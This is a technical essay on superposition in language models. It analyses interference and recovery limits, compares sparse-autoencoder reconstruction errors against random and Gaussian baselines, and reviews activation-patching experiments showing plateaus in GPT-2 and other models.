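Uniqueness is much easier to lose when we allow some error. Jeong and Kim describe approximation and recovery as dual problems. A dictionary that approximates everything well should offer several representations of each point, while recovery requires a single correct one. In the first case, at a tolerance of 11%, a random point is close to about 6 × 10¹¹ subspaces on average, so a good fit by one set of 100 features would hardly be evidence that those features are the correct ones.

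Real activations are not random points, so we also need to know how much noise would hide the true features. Fletcher and colleagues worked this out for one active feature in a large random dictionary. In high dimensions, the nearest line switches abruptly from almost always right to almost always wrong as the signal-to-noise ratio falls below a critical value. At that value, the noise's share of the squared length is about equal to the tolerance at which the volume bound reaches 1. With 20,000 lines in 768 dimensions, that share is about 98%.

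They could not extend the proof to several active features, because a point's distances to subspaces that share directions are not independent. Partial mistakes also become easier to make. If 100 orthogonal features are active at equal strength, leaving one out removes only 1% of the squared length, so ten features could be missing within a 10% tolerance.

### Interference and coherence

The tests so far allow an unlimited search for the best explanation. A layer of a neural network has to make do with something closer to a single dot product per feature. Reading feature i this way gives

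fᵢ·a = zᵢ + Σ zⱼ(fᵢ·fⱼ), summing over the other active features j

The sum is the interference. One measure of how large it can get is the coherence of the directions, which is the largest absolute dot product between any two of them. The three colour directions have a coherence of 1/2, the lowest possible for three directions in a plane because it equals the Welch–Rankin bound. Sets that reach the bound are equiangular, meaning every pair has the same absolute dot product.

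Typical interference is much smaller than coherence alone would suggest, because positive and negative terms partly cancel. The squared coordinates of a unit vector in d dimensions add up to 1, so its squared dot product with a random direction averages 1/d. If k features are active with strength 1 and their overlaps with an inactive feature are independent, the variances add up to k/d, so typical interference is about √(k/d), as estimated earlier.

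Ivanitskiy and colleagues get the same result when the directions are fixed and only the choice of active features is random. The directions form a tight frame, a set of n unit vectors spread so evenly that their squared dot products with any unit vector add up to n/d. If each feature is active with probability k/n, independently of the others, the variance of the interference is at most (k/n) × (n/d) = k/d.

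An interference of 0.2 is small next to a true signal of 1, but it affects tens of thousands of inactive features at once. The next table shows how many inactive features would be wrongly counted as active, with a readout above 0.5, if interference followed a bell curve.

| d | n | k | Typical interference | Inactive features above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 20,000 | 100 | 0.36 | about 1,650 |
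| 768 | 20,000 | 30 | 0.20 | about 110 |
| 2,304 | 16,384 | 100 | 0.21 | about 130 |
| 4,096 | 100,000 | 100 | 0.16 | about 70 |

The bell curve is a reasonable assumption for random directions. In *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, Vompa (2026) ran 40,000 simulated trials for each of many combinations of size and sparsity, with up to 24 active features in up to 512 dimensions. The bell-curve estimate of the failure rate was close to the measured rate when failures were rare.

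In the first row, false alarms outnumber real features by more than 16 to 1. Even the last row has about 70 false alarms for 100 real features. To reduce the expected number of false alarms to one, the number of active features would have to fall to about 13 in the 768-dimensional model, 39 in the 2,304-dimensional one and 56 in the 4,096-dimensional one. A model could also reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, though it would then miss weak features, or by suppressing the false signals in later layers.

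### How many active features a readout can recover

Ivanitskiy and colleagues turned this kind of estimate into theorems. In their model each feature is either off or on at strength 1. They use the readout from the 2022 toy models, ReLU(WᵀWx + b), which succeeds if its output is positive for exactly the active features.

For typical sets, in which each feature is active independently with the same probability, they prove that recovery succeeds with high probability for up to about d/log n active features. The directions must form a nearly tight frame with low coherence. If the readout must succeed for every possible set, the limit is much lower. It is at least of order √(d/log n) for random directions and of order √d for equiangular ones.

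The square root appears because some sets of features can all interfere in the same direction. Each overlap is about 1/√d, so k overlaps with the same sign add up to about k/√d, instead of about √(k/d) when the signs are mixed. For example, with 100,000 random feature directions in 4,096 dimensions, any one inactive feature would show a false signal of about 5.3 if the 100 features with the largest positive overlaps with it were all active. That is more than five times a real signal. The eight with the largest overlaps are enough to produce a false signal of 0.5.

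Orders of growth can be misleading at realistic sizes because the constants matter. For d = 4,096 and n = 100,000, the theorem for random directions guarantees recovery of every set of up to 3 features and rules out such a guarantee above 215. For an equiangular set of directions, the exact limit would be 33. The theorem for typical sets guarantees 90% success for only about 25 features, even if the coherence is as low as the Welch–Rankin bound allows. So in the equiangular case, the guarantee for every set covers more features at this size, though it should be harder to meet, and the guarantee for typical sets covers more only in wider models. The equiangular figures are also idealised. Except in special cases, such sets of directions exist only when 1 divided by the coherence is an odd whole number, and here it would be about 65.3.

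### Storing features and reading them

The k² in Garg and colleagues' requirement for linear reading comes from the same worst case. Their construction makes every overlap smaller than ε/k, where ε is the acceptable error, so even k overlaps with the same sign can't add up to more than ε. Random directions achieve this if d is about a constant times k² log n/ε².

Vompa points out that this requirement covers every possible set of k features, whereas a network processes one input at a time. For any one set, chosen independently of random directions, linear readouts are accurate with high probability if

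d ≥ (2k/ε²) · ln(2n/δ)

where δ is the acceptable chance of failure. This version leaves out a further allowance for noise. The number of dimensions now grows in proportion to k instead of k².

Putting in numbers makes the gap clearer. Take 100 active features out of 100,000, an error of at most 0.5 and a 10% chance of failure:

- Storing the features so that a nonlinear method can recover them takes a multiple of k ln(n/k), which is about 700 dimensions. The size of the multiple depends on the method.
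- Reading one typical set linearly takes about 11,600 dimensions by Vompa's formula.
- Reading every set linearly would take about 29,000 dimensions with ideal equiangular directions, if such a set existed. The random construction used by Garg and colleagues would need about 2 million, far more than the 100,000 that would give each feature a dimension of its own.

The theorem that roughly k² dimensions are necessary doesn't apply here, because for k = 100 and ε = 0.5 it holds only when there are more than 20 million features. A model with 4,096 dimensions could therefore store these features but still be unable to read them all accurately in one step.

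Vompa's guarantee assumes that feature directions are unrelated to which features occur together. Training probably violates this assumption. Vompa cites work in which features that occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December", have similar directions, so that their interference helps the readout. This arrangement could cause errors for an unusual combination like "Christmas in July". Learned directions may therefore work better than random ones on ordinary text and worse on unusual text.

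Coherence is also a poor guide to readability if the probe vectors can differ from the feature directions. Garg and colleagues construct a set of nearly parallel feature directions from which linear probes can still read each feature accurately. They start with nearly orthogonal directions and add the same large vector to all of them. They then add a different large vector, nearly orthogonal to the first, to all the probes, so the added vectors barely affect the readings.

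This is an extreme case of a constant vector making errors look small. Suppose the shared part accounts for 90% of the squared length of each feature vector. With 100 features active at equal strength, the shared parts add up in one direction while the remaining parts mostly do not, so the shared direction makes up about 99.9% of the activation's squared length. An approximation using only that direction would pass a 10% tolerance but give no information about which features are active.

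A dense remainder, the part of an activation that no feature explains, could make the activation's position weak evidence of sparsity while barely affecting how well probes work. Suppose the remainder makes up 20% of the squared length and has no preferred direction. In the 4,096-dimensional example, it raises the typical readout error only from 0.16 to 0.17. But it also puts 20% of the activation's squared length outside the subspace of its active features, and in the 768-dimensional model with 100 active features, a random point may be that close to the allowed region too.

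### Reading in several steps

A nonlinear method can do better than a single dot product by repeatedly correcting its estimate. *Sampling and reconstructing signals from a union of linear subspaces* (Blumensath, 2009) analyses one that starts with a guess at the strengths, computes the activation they would produce and uses the difference from the actual activation to adjust them. It then keeps only the k largest strengths and repeats. The method finds a nearly optimal answer in a limited number of steps, even for signals that are only close to the union, provided the map from strengths to activations roughly preserves distances between sparse sets of strengths. The largest factor by which the map stretches these squared distances must be less than 1.5 times the smallest.

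Vompa argues that standard sparse autoencoders are subject to the limits of linear reading because they read features in one step, whereas transformers can implement iterative methods across their layers. If so, a language model could have more features active at once than a sparse autoencoder can find, and L0 would underestimate k. Because the volume bound is very sensitive to k, the allowed region would then be larger than an estimate based on L0.

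If a model reads its features in one step, the allowed region has to be small. In 4,096 dimensions with 100,000 features, we found that about 56 active features produce one false alarm on average. For that many active features, the formula of Fletcher and colleagues gives a minimum average error of 74% for a random point. For 13 active features in the 768-dimensional model, it gives 69%. A 10% tolerance might exclude almost nothing in only one case, with 100 active features in 768 dimensions, and that case produces 1,650 false alarms. A model could use that many active features only if it decoded them over several layers, needed only the strongest of them, or arranged their directions much better than chance.

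## Observation: are recorded activations sparse combinations of features?

Researchers can test the prediction by recording a model's activations on ordinary text and checking how well a few dictionary directions reconstruct each one. Sparse autoencoders often do this with a small error. The error could be small because activations are spiky, lying near many small subspaces, as superposition predicts, or because most of their variance is in a few directions. For example, a Gaussian cloud that is long along some axes and flat along others is easy to compress, even though it has no spikes and contains no features.

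### Reconstruction by sparse autoencoders

The table compares the error of SAEs for two models against the lowest average error that any dictionary of the same size could achieve on random points, according to the formula of Fletcher and colleagues. The Gemma figures come from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026). The Qwen figures come from *qwen3 0.6b SAE*, one person's public release, so they warrant more caution.

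| Model and layer | d | Dictionary size | L0 | Unexplained variance | Least error for random points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 2,304 | 73,728 | 160 | 15% | 26% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, layer 0 | 1,024 | 32,768 | 50 | 30% | 38% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, layers 2–7 | 1,024 | 32,768 | 49–50 | 0.4–1.1% | 38% |

Every SAE in the table beats the limit for random points, so these activations are not spread evenly over all directions. This doesn't show that they are spiky, because a Gaussian cloud with no features can also beat the limit if its variance is uneven. For example, if a Gaussian cloud in 2,304 dimensions has variance proportional to 1/i along its i-th main axis, an SAE could give each axis two entries, one for each end, and keep the 160 largest strengths. It would use 4,608 entries and miss only about 23% of the variance, which is already below the 26% limit. The other 69,000 entries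 could lower its error further. The 15% error for Gemma is therefore weak evidence of spikes unless we know how an equally uneven Gaussian would score.

Unexplained variance can be misleading, and the release calls explained variance "a blunt ruler". In the Qwen figures, unexplained variance falls from 26% at layer 1 to 0.4% at layer 2, but features are unlikely to become so much sparser in a single layer. A more likely explanation is that a few directions acquire enormous variance. If one direction held 98% of the variance, an SAE could reconstruct that direction perfectly, miss 30% of the remaining variance, and still leave only 0.6% of the total unexplained.

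If activations contained a fixed number of equally strong features, the error should stop falling once L0 reached that number. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) gives errors for Gemma 2 2B at several settings. For one SAE type with a dictionary of 16,384 entries, raising L0 from 20 to 40 cut the squared error by 21%, and quadrupling the dictionary at an L0 of 40 cut it by another 12%. We would expect this steady improvement if features varied widely in strength, but an uneven cloud would also produce it.

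Newer SAE collections cover much larger models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs for Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters. These SAEs have about 16,000 to a million entries and target L0s from 10 to 150. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) lists the medium L0 setting as 30–60 active entries. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) presents SAEs for the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose activations have 2,048 dimensions, Qwen reports 131,072 entries, 100 of them active.

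Some of these settings would test the prediction poorly. The smallest Gemma 3 model has 640 dimensions, so with a million entries and 150 of them active, an exhaustive search could probably approximate even random points to within a percent or two.

### One cluster per activation

Heimersheim tried a much cruder method, K-means clustering, on Pythia-70M, a small model with 512 dimensions. K-means sorts activations into a fixed number of clusters and replaces each activation with the centre of its cluster. This amounts to sparse coding with a single active entry (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024, *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*). With about 4,000 or 16,000 clusters, K-means explained 72–87% of the variance at layers 3 and 4. That is comparable to standard SAEs, though better SAEs often exceed 90%.

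His first version reported that K-means explained up to 90% of the variance, as much as SAEs that used more than 100 entries. That version used a different formula for explained variance, and he corrected the numbers after other researchers questioned them. He concluded that the corrected result was evidence neither for nor against SAEs.

One reply reported a similar comparison on GPT-2 with 3,072 dictionary entries for each method. K-means explained about 87% of the variance, and an SAE with 32 active entries explained about 95%. The dictionaries are the same size, but the SAE uses much more information to describe each activation. Naming one cluster out of 3,072 takes about 12 bits, while naming 32 entries takes about 250, and the SAE also records 32 strengths. The drop in unexplained variance from about 13% to 5% shows that activations clearly contain something a single cluster misses,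 but the extra information would also reduce the error if activations formed a smooth, uneven cloud.

Random data would be the useful control. Heimersheim tentatively reported that K-means explained 70–85% of the variance in random data too, but he warned readers not to trust this because he had not checked the code. The figure can't be right for random data with equal variance in all 512 dimensions, because Shannon's limit implies that 16,384 cluster centres can explain at most 4% of the variance of fresh points from such data. To reach 70%, Gaussian data would need most of their variance in about 16 directions or fewer. So either the variance of his random data was extremely uneven across directions or the code was wrong. If he had given the random data the same variance in each direction as the real activations, the result would suggest that K-means does well on Pythia for reasons unrelated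 to features.

### Early measurements of sparsity

*Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (2023) used more careful controls. Deng, Tao and Benton fitted a dictionary by sparse coding, which searches for the best feature strengths for each activation instead of computing them in one step. They wanted a measure of sparsity that did not depend on the overall scale of the activations or count negligible strengths as full features. Their preferred measure divides the final loss by λ, the weight on the sparsity penalty, and by the average size of the largest strength. When reconstruction is perfect, this is roughly the sum of the strengths divided by the largest one. An activation with strengths 1, 1 and 0.5 would count as having 2.5 features.

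On synthetic data, the measure closely matched the true number of active features up to about 20, then levelled off. It also separated three sparse data sets from three non-sparse ones. The token embeddings of BERT, TinyStories and GPT models scored much lower than a standard Gaussian, so they looked sparser. In four small BERT models run on Wikipedia abstracts, activations looked sparse at every layer, and sparsest in the first and last.

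These results support sparsity in small models, but the measure would not reliably distinguish 50 active features from 100. The standard Gaussian is also a weak control, since it has equal variance in every direction. Deng and his co-authors found another limit, which fits the theory. When there are far more features than dimensions, even truly sparse data start to look Gaussian.

### Heavy tails after removing the unevenness

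Before looking for spikes, we can remove unevenness by whitening the data, which means rotating and rescaling them so that every direction has variance 1 and perpendicular directions are uncorrelated. This turns any Gaussian cloud, however uneven, into a ball that looks the same in every direction. Independent component analysis (ICA) then searches for the axes along which the distribution of the whitened data is least like a bell curve.

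In *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023) applied ICA to word embeddings in seven languages and to 100,000 token representations from BERT. The resulting axes were far more non-Gaussian than the original coordinates or the axes of greatest variance. Many had a clear meaning. For example, the word "ferrari" scored highly on one axis for cars and another for Italian things. They described the distribution as having a "spiky shape", two years before Heimersheim used the same adjective.

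If activations are spiky, their projections onto a rare feature's direction should have a heavy tail, with a narrow peak around zero and a few values far out to one side, as predicted earlier for probe scores. Kurtosis, the average fourth power of the values after centring them and scaling their variance to 1, measures how heavy the tails are. It is 3 for a bell curve and about 98 for a feature that is on at constant strength for 1% of tokens.

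Superposition hides much of this effect because interference from other features adds spread. With 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions and 100 active on a typical token, a feature active on 1% of tokens would have a kurtosis of about 11 along its direction, and one active on 0.1% would have only about 4.5. Along a random direction, many small contributions add up, so the kurtosis would be about 3.03, almost the same as a bell curve's 3. Spikes are therefore easy to miss in any direction that does not match a feature.

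Variation in the length of activations alone could also produce heavy tails. But in whitened data those tails would be about equally heavy in every direction, whereas Yamagiwa and his colleagues found that particular axes stood out. These axes are unlikely to be due to chance, because embeddings trained separately in different languages yielded matching ones. These findings are better evidence of spikes than any reconstruction error, although small, distant clusters would look similar in projection.

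The result is hard to apply to current language models because most of the data were word embeddings, and BERT is much older and smaller than today's models. ICA also finds at most as many axes as the space has dimensions, so it can't show that there are more features than dimensions.

### Untrained networks

If spikes come from features that a model has learned, they should be absent before training. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of them with random weights. In many settings, the SAEs explained similar amounts of variance in both, and their entries scored about equally well on an automated test of interpretability.

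The SAEs did much worse on a control in which every token received fresh random noise instead of its usual embedding. This control is easy to outperform, because SAEs with 32 active entries and 64 times as many entries as dimensions could explain at most 18% of the variance of such noise for the largest model.

A random transformer still gives each token a consistent embedding, and the residual stream carries that embedding through every layer. The SAE for the largest model had 262,144 entries, about five for each token in Pythia's vocabulary, so it could do well by recognising tokens. Consistent with this explanation, SAE entries in the random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens. In the trained models, they became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, as we would expect if those layers represent more abstract properties.

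Heap's team considered two general explanations. Language may already be sparse, and random layers may preserve that sparsity, because multiplying a sparse sum of directions by a matrix gives another sparse sum, with different directions. Random layers may also make activations look sparse. In a toy experiment, the outputs of a random two-layer network were nearly as easy to compress when the input was Gaussian as when it was truly sparse.

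Activation space could therefore be spiky in an untrained model. Sparse reconstruction alone is poor evidence that a model learned to store features in superposition, so the same test is needed on a random network of the same shape.

### Random dictionaries

Korznikov's team randomised the SAE instead of the model. They fixed all 73,728 directions at random values and trained only the rest of the SAE. On Gemma 2 2B, with 160 active entries, this version left 42% of the variance unexplained, nearly three times as much as the fully trained SAE, so learning the directions clearly helps. But a random dictionary used in this way on random points would leave nearly 60% unexplained. The activations therefore have structure that makes them easier to reconstruct even from random directions, and unevenness alone could provide it.

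A softer version let each direction move as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at least 0.8. It missed only 21%. Korznikov and colleagues treat this as another random baseline that nearly matches a trained SAE, but the constraint is loose. A direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that starting point. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so reaching 0.6 takes a great deal of learning. The fully frozen version is the cleaner control, and trained SAEs beat it easily on reconstruction.

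The trained versions didn't beat the frozen ones as easily on other tests. In one test of whether a single entry could identify a concept such as sentiment, both scored 0.70. With so many random directions, some will match a concept by chance.

### Directions that are nearly always in use

Many SAEs contain dense entries, which are active on more than 10% of tokens. These could be training artefacts or reflect a part of the activation that isn't sparse. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. They removed the subspace spanned by the dense entries from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense entries. Removing the subspace spanned by the same number of ordinary entries had no such effect, so the density came from the activations.

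Dense entries often came in pairs pointing in nearly opposite directions. SAE strengths cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two entries to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Some pairs tracked the position in a sentence or paragraph, and others affected how confident the model was about the next token. A third group is harder to reconcile with features of fixed meaning. For example, one pair distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, but healthcare from a press conference in another.

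Dense directions belong to nearly every allowed subspace, so it matters how many there are. The percentages that Sun and colleagues report for layer 25 imply about 120 dense entries in a dictionary of 16,384. If they all form pairs, they span about 60 of the 2,304 dimensions. That is few enough that the prediction still holds, even though this layer, just before the output, has unusually many dense entries. But they also account for at least 12 of the active entries on an average token, so L0 overstates the size of the sparse part of the activation.

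McDougall's team found that a strong enough penalty can eliminate every dictionary entry that is active on more than 10% of tokens. This doesn't necessarily contradict the removal experiment, because an SAE could split one dense signal among several entries that each respond to part of its range. The activations may therefore contain dense signals even when the dictionary has no dense entries.

### What the reconstructions miss

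*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) directly studied SAE error, the part of an activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Earlier work had found that this error falls as dictionaries grow, but apparently towards a floor above zero. That floor might be the unexplained remainder r from the first section.

A linear map from activations to SAE errors, fitted on about 247,000 activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, predicted 15–72% of the variation in the errors, depending on the SAE. Random errors would not be predictable in this way, but an SAE that consistently reconstructed some directions poorly would make predictable errors, whether those directions held rare features or a dense signal. The predictable share was smaller for larger dictionaries, which suggests that part of it consists of features that smaller dictionaries lack.

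The unpredictable part, by contrast, stayed roughly constant in the middle layers as dictionaries grew by orders of magnitude at a fixed L0. If that trend continues, no dictionary will be large enough to remove it. Engels and colleagues also replaced the SAE's one-step encoder with an iterative search for better strengths, but this reduced the unpredictable part only slightly.

Either dense structure or the limit on L0 would explain the constant part. Suppose a typical activation has 200 features and the SAE may use 60. It has to drop the weakest 140 however large its dictionary is, and which ones it drops changes from token to token, so a linear map can't predict them well. The unpredictable error did shrink when L0 increased, which fits the explanation based on the L0 limit. If the constant part remained at high L0, that would be stronger evidence of dense structure.

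### Counting active features

O'Neill and his co-authors proved that a one-step SAE encoder cannot recover the correct strengths for every sparse combination when there are more features than dimensions, even when a slower method could. This is another reason not to treat L0 as k.

Measuring the local dimension of the activations gives an estimate of k, the number of active features, without a dictionary. Near a given activation, the strengths of the active features can vary while the set stays the same. If those strengths vary independently, the nearby activations fill a k-dimensional region. In a region of dimension m, the number of neighbours within a small distance r grows in proportion to r^m, so counting neighbours at several distances gives an estimate of m.

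The estimate needs an impractical amount of data. If m is 100, halving the distance to the nearest neighbours takes 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, times as many tokens. With any realistic sample, an activation's nearest neighbours will differ from it in many features, and the estimate will reflect broad similarities between texts instead of the local subspace. A low estimate would not by itself contradict an L0 of 100, because feature strengths could also vary together, leaving fewer degrees of freedom than active features.

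### Different dictionaries, similar errors

Korznikov's team also tested SAEs on synthetic data with known features. They placed 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and L0. When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true directions (one recovered 3 of the 3,200). The fourth type, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of entries for each activation, recovered 99.9%.

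The 67% is less impressive than it looks, because a dictionary of 3,200 random directions, unrelated to the true ones, would explain roughly 60–70% in so few dimensions. The setting is also harsher than Gemma 2 2B, because 20 active features in 100 dimensions have a typical interference of 0.45, compared with 0.26 for 160 features in the model's 2,304 dimensions. The experiment shows that an SAE can reach a respectable score without finding the features, but it doesn't show that SAEs fail this badly on language models.

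When some features were much more common than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the features and the others found 7–9%, nearly all of them common. These percentages exaggerate how much the SAEs missed, because the most common 43% of features account for about 99% of all feature occurrences in this data set, and the most common 7–9% account for about half. An SAE could miss most features and still describe where most activations lie.

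Dictionary size is also an unreliable guide to the number of features. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (Lee, Davies et al., 2025) compared the largest overlap between dictionary directions with a theoretical bound on how large it needs to be. The bound is about 0.51 for 20,000 directions in 768 dimensions, and trained SAEs often exceeded such bounds. Opposite pairs, whose overlap is close to 1 in absolute value, would be enough to cause this, as would several entries for versions of the same feature. In either case, the dictionary has more entries than the model has separate directions.

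Dictionaries trained on the same data can also differ despite having similar errors. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compared several types of dictionary on the vision model DINOv2, training each type from different random starting points. With 32 active entries, TopK explained 96% of the variance and another type, Matryoshka, explained 95%. But on a scale where 1 means identical dictionaries, agreement between runs was 0.90 for TopK and 0.67 for Matryoshka. A low error can show that activations lie near a collection of small subspaces, provided an equally uneven Gaussian has a higher error, but it can't establish which directions the model uses.

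## Experiment: moving real activations and watching the output

To learn how a model responds to activations that no text produces, researchers move a real activation to a new point and let the model continue from there. The output often barely changes until the activation has moved a long way, and then changes abruptly. We might have expected it to change quickly, because if activations lie near many small subspaces, most large moves lead to disallowed points.

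### How to move an activation

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, used GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, and ten-token passages of web text. Their experiments follow these steps:

1. Run the model on a passage and record the activation at the last token after the first layer.
2. Choose a direction and move the activation some distance that way.
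3. Run the model on the same passage again, but put the moved activation in place of the original. Researchers call this activation patching.
4. Let the remaining layers run normally, and measure how far the result is from the original one.
5. Repeat with larger moves.

A move in a straight line usually changes the activation's length as well as its direction. To separate the two, Heimersheim and Mendel also rotated activations at constant length:

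a(θ) = cos θ · a + sin θ · ‖a‖ · u

θ is the angle of the move, and u is a unit vector perpendicular to a, on the side of the chosen target. At 90° the moved activation has no component along the original, and at 180° it points in the opposite direction from the original.

Researchers commonly measure the effect of moving an activation in two ways. One is the KL divergence between the old and new next-token probabilities, which is zero when they are identical and grows as they become more different. The other is the Euclidean distance between the old and new activations in a late layer.

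KL divergence can make a model look more robust than it is. For small changes it grows with the square of the change, so its curve starts out flat for any network. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) got a step-like KL curve even when they moved the activation in a straight line after the last layer, where no later layer could have corrected the change. They preferred to measure the distance between final-layer activations. By that measure, the activation plateau around a real activation is a shallow linear slope that steepens farther out.

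### Real and random starting points

Heimersheim and Mendel pushed real activations in random directions and, for comparison, did the same to randomly generated points. The KL divergence barely changed for real activations until the angle reached about 40°, but it rose immediately for random points. The flat start inherent to KL divergence can't explain the difference, because both curves use that measure.

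An angle of 40° is large for these activations. Giglemiani's team, using the same model and layer, reports a typical length of about 56 and a typical distance between two activations of about 40. Heimersheim and Mendel report a typical distance of about 50. Two vectors of length 56 that are 40 to 50 apart form an angle of 42–53°, so a 40° rotation is most of the typical angle between two real activations.

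To make the comparison fair, Heimersheim and Mendel drew the random points from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations, which gives them the same spread along each direction. They also chose the random directions by aiming at points drawn this way. The model was much less sensitive to directions chosen uniformly from the whole space.

This is what we should expect if activations vary mostly in a few directions and later layers mostly use those. Suppose 90% of the variance were in 50 of GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions. A uniformly random push would put only about 6.5% of its squared length there, while a push with matched covariance would put about 90% there. The uniform push might have little effect on the output because it mostly misses those 50 dimensions. A real feature direction would then look special next to it, even if it were no more important than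 any other direction within them.

The difference between real and random points disappeared when Heimersheim perturbed the twelfth layer instead of the second. This suggests that the difference comes from processing in the layers in between, not from the final conversion of activations into probabilities.

Lawrence Chan, who had worked on the theory of computation in superposition, commented that the results would hold even without superposition. He argued that a model that predicts text well has to give similar outputs for many slightly different activations. For example, putting different worked examples before the same exam question changes the activations slightly but not the answer. The model doesn't have to behave this way around activations that text never produces. Heimersheim accepted that the experiment couldn't distinguish superposition from its absence, but replied that Chan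 had explained why a model should be robust, not how it does this. Some mechanism still has to shrink the disturbance, perhaps just neurons that respond only above a threshold.

### A flaw in the test of directions

Heimersheim and Mendel also found that pushing one real activation towards another changed the output sooner than pushing it towards a random point, even when the random points were drawn with the same covariance as real activations. They used the difference between two real activations as a rough stand-in for a feature direction, since it should involve far fewer features than a random direction.

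*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) found a problem with this comparison. The direction from activation A to a target T is T − A, so moving along it also removes part of A. Earlier work had found that removing an active feature disturbs a model much more than doubling it. Lee and Heimersheim therefore built directions that leave A out, using the difference between two other real activations or between two random points with matched covariance. They tested these in the middle of GPT-2 small on about two million tokens. The two kinds of direction now had almost the same average effect. Heimersheim added a note to the 2024 results that he was less confident in the claim about directions.

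The source of the original difference is less clear. Both of the original directions contained −A, so that component alone doesn't explain why one had a larger effect. The destination may matter. A path from A to a real target ends at a real activation with its own definite prediction, unlike a path to a random point or one that adds the difference between two other activations to A. Individual curves could also differ in shape in ways the averages don't show, a limitation that Lee and Heimersheim acknowledge.

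The better baseline also made SAE errors look less unusual. Wes Gurnee had found that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction changed GPT-2's predictions far more than moving it the same distance in a uniformly random direction. This seemed pathological, as if SAEs systematically lost something important. Lee and Heimersheim instead used random directions whose covariance matched that of real activations. They found that SAE errors had roughly the same effect as these random changes, larger in some layers and smaller in others. The errors still matter to the model, but apparently no more than other changes of the same size within the part of the space where activations vary.

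Lee and Heimersheim also tested end-to-end SAEs, which researchers train to preserve the model's output instead of the activation. These SAEs often reconstruct an activation far from the original. When Lee and Heimersheim moved activations towards and beyond such reconstructions, the output changed little up to a distance of about 50, then changed sharply. The average distance between two real activations in that layer is 82. End-to-end training can therefore find distant points that later layers process almost like the original.

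### Stable regions between two texts

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) moved a model's activation in a straight line from its value on one text to its value on another. They used OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. For each pair of texts, they took the last token's activations after the first layer, patched 50 points along the line between them into the model's run on the first text, and measured how much the final activation changed.

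In one pair, the texts were "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words with "in" replacing "very". The output hardly changed near either end of the line but changed sharply in between. For a pair of similar texts, in which a dusty book released "a cloud of mist" or "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate along the line. Janiak and colleagues concluded that activation space contains stable regions, and that the two house texts lie in different regions while the book texts probably share one.

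Their curves show the change in output as a fraction of the total change for that pair. A nearly straight line therefore shows only that the output doesn't jump suddenly between two similar texts, not that it is the same for both. In larger Qwen2 models, similar and dissimilar pairs differed less from each other. The team suggests this is because more capable models make finer distinctions even between very similar texts.

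In tests with 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from books, the jumps were sharper in larger models and became sharper as training progressed. Models with random weights produced nearly straight curves, so the plateaus come from training. SAE reconstruction, by contrast, often works about as well on untrained networks as on trained ones.

Janiak's team also mapped the output across flat slices of activation space, each passing through three real activations. Early in training, the output changed gradually across a slice, but later the slice split into large patches of nearly constant output with narrow borders. These patches seem much larger than polytopes, the regions within which a ReLU network is exactly linear. A path between the activations of two unrelated texts appears to cross only one patch border, though many neurons probably switch on or off along it. The team had no direct estimate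 of the patches' size or number.

They found similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim have since found plateaus in six newer models, including Gemma-2-9B, by rotating activations without changing their length.

### How plateaus build up across layers

In GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, the plateaus build up over successive layers. Interpolating between the activations for "The house was big" and "The house was in" produces only faint plateaus in the next layer. Each further layer flattens the two ends of the curve and steepens the middle. The sharpness of the curve depends mostly on the number of layers between the patch and the measurement, although early layers sharpen it more than late ones. Some pairs of sentences never produce a jump.

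Small effects in each layer can produce a sharp switch between the two texts if they multiply. Suppose each of 35 layers makes the curve 10% steeper at its midpoint and 10% flatter near its ends. The final slope is then 1.1³⁵ ≈ 28 times the original at the midpoint and 0.9³⁵ ≈ 0.025 times the original near the ends.

Freezing parts of the network shows which components produce the plateaus. Fixing every attention layer's output at its average along the path hardly changes them. Fixing the MLP outputs in the same way removes them completely, so the plateaus depend on the MLPs responding to the changing activation. However, with the MLP outputs fixed, the residual stream carries the interpolated point forward almost unaltered, so we would expect a nearly straight line. The more informative result is that attention contributes so little, even though it is also nonlinear.

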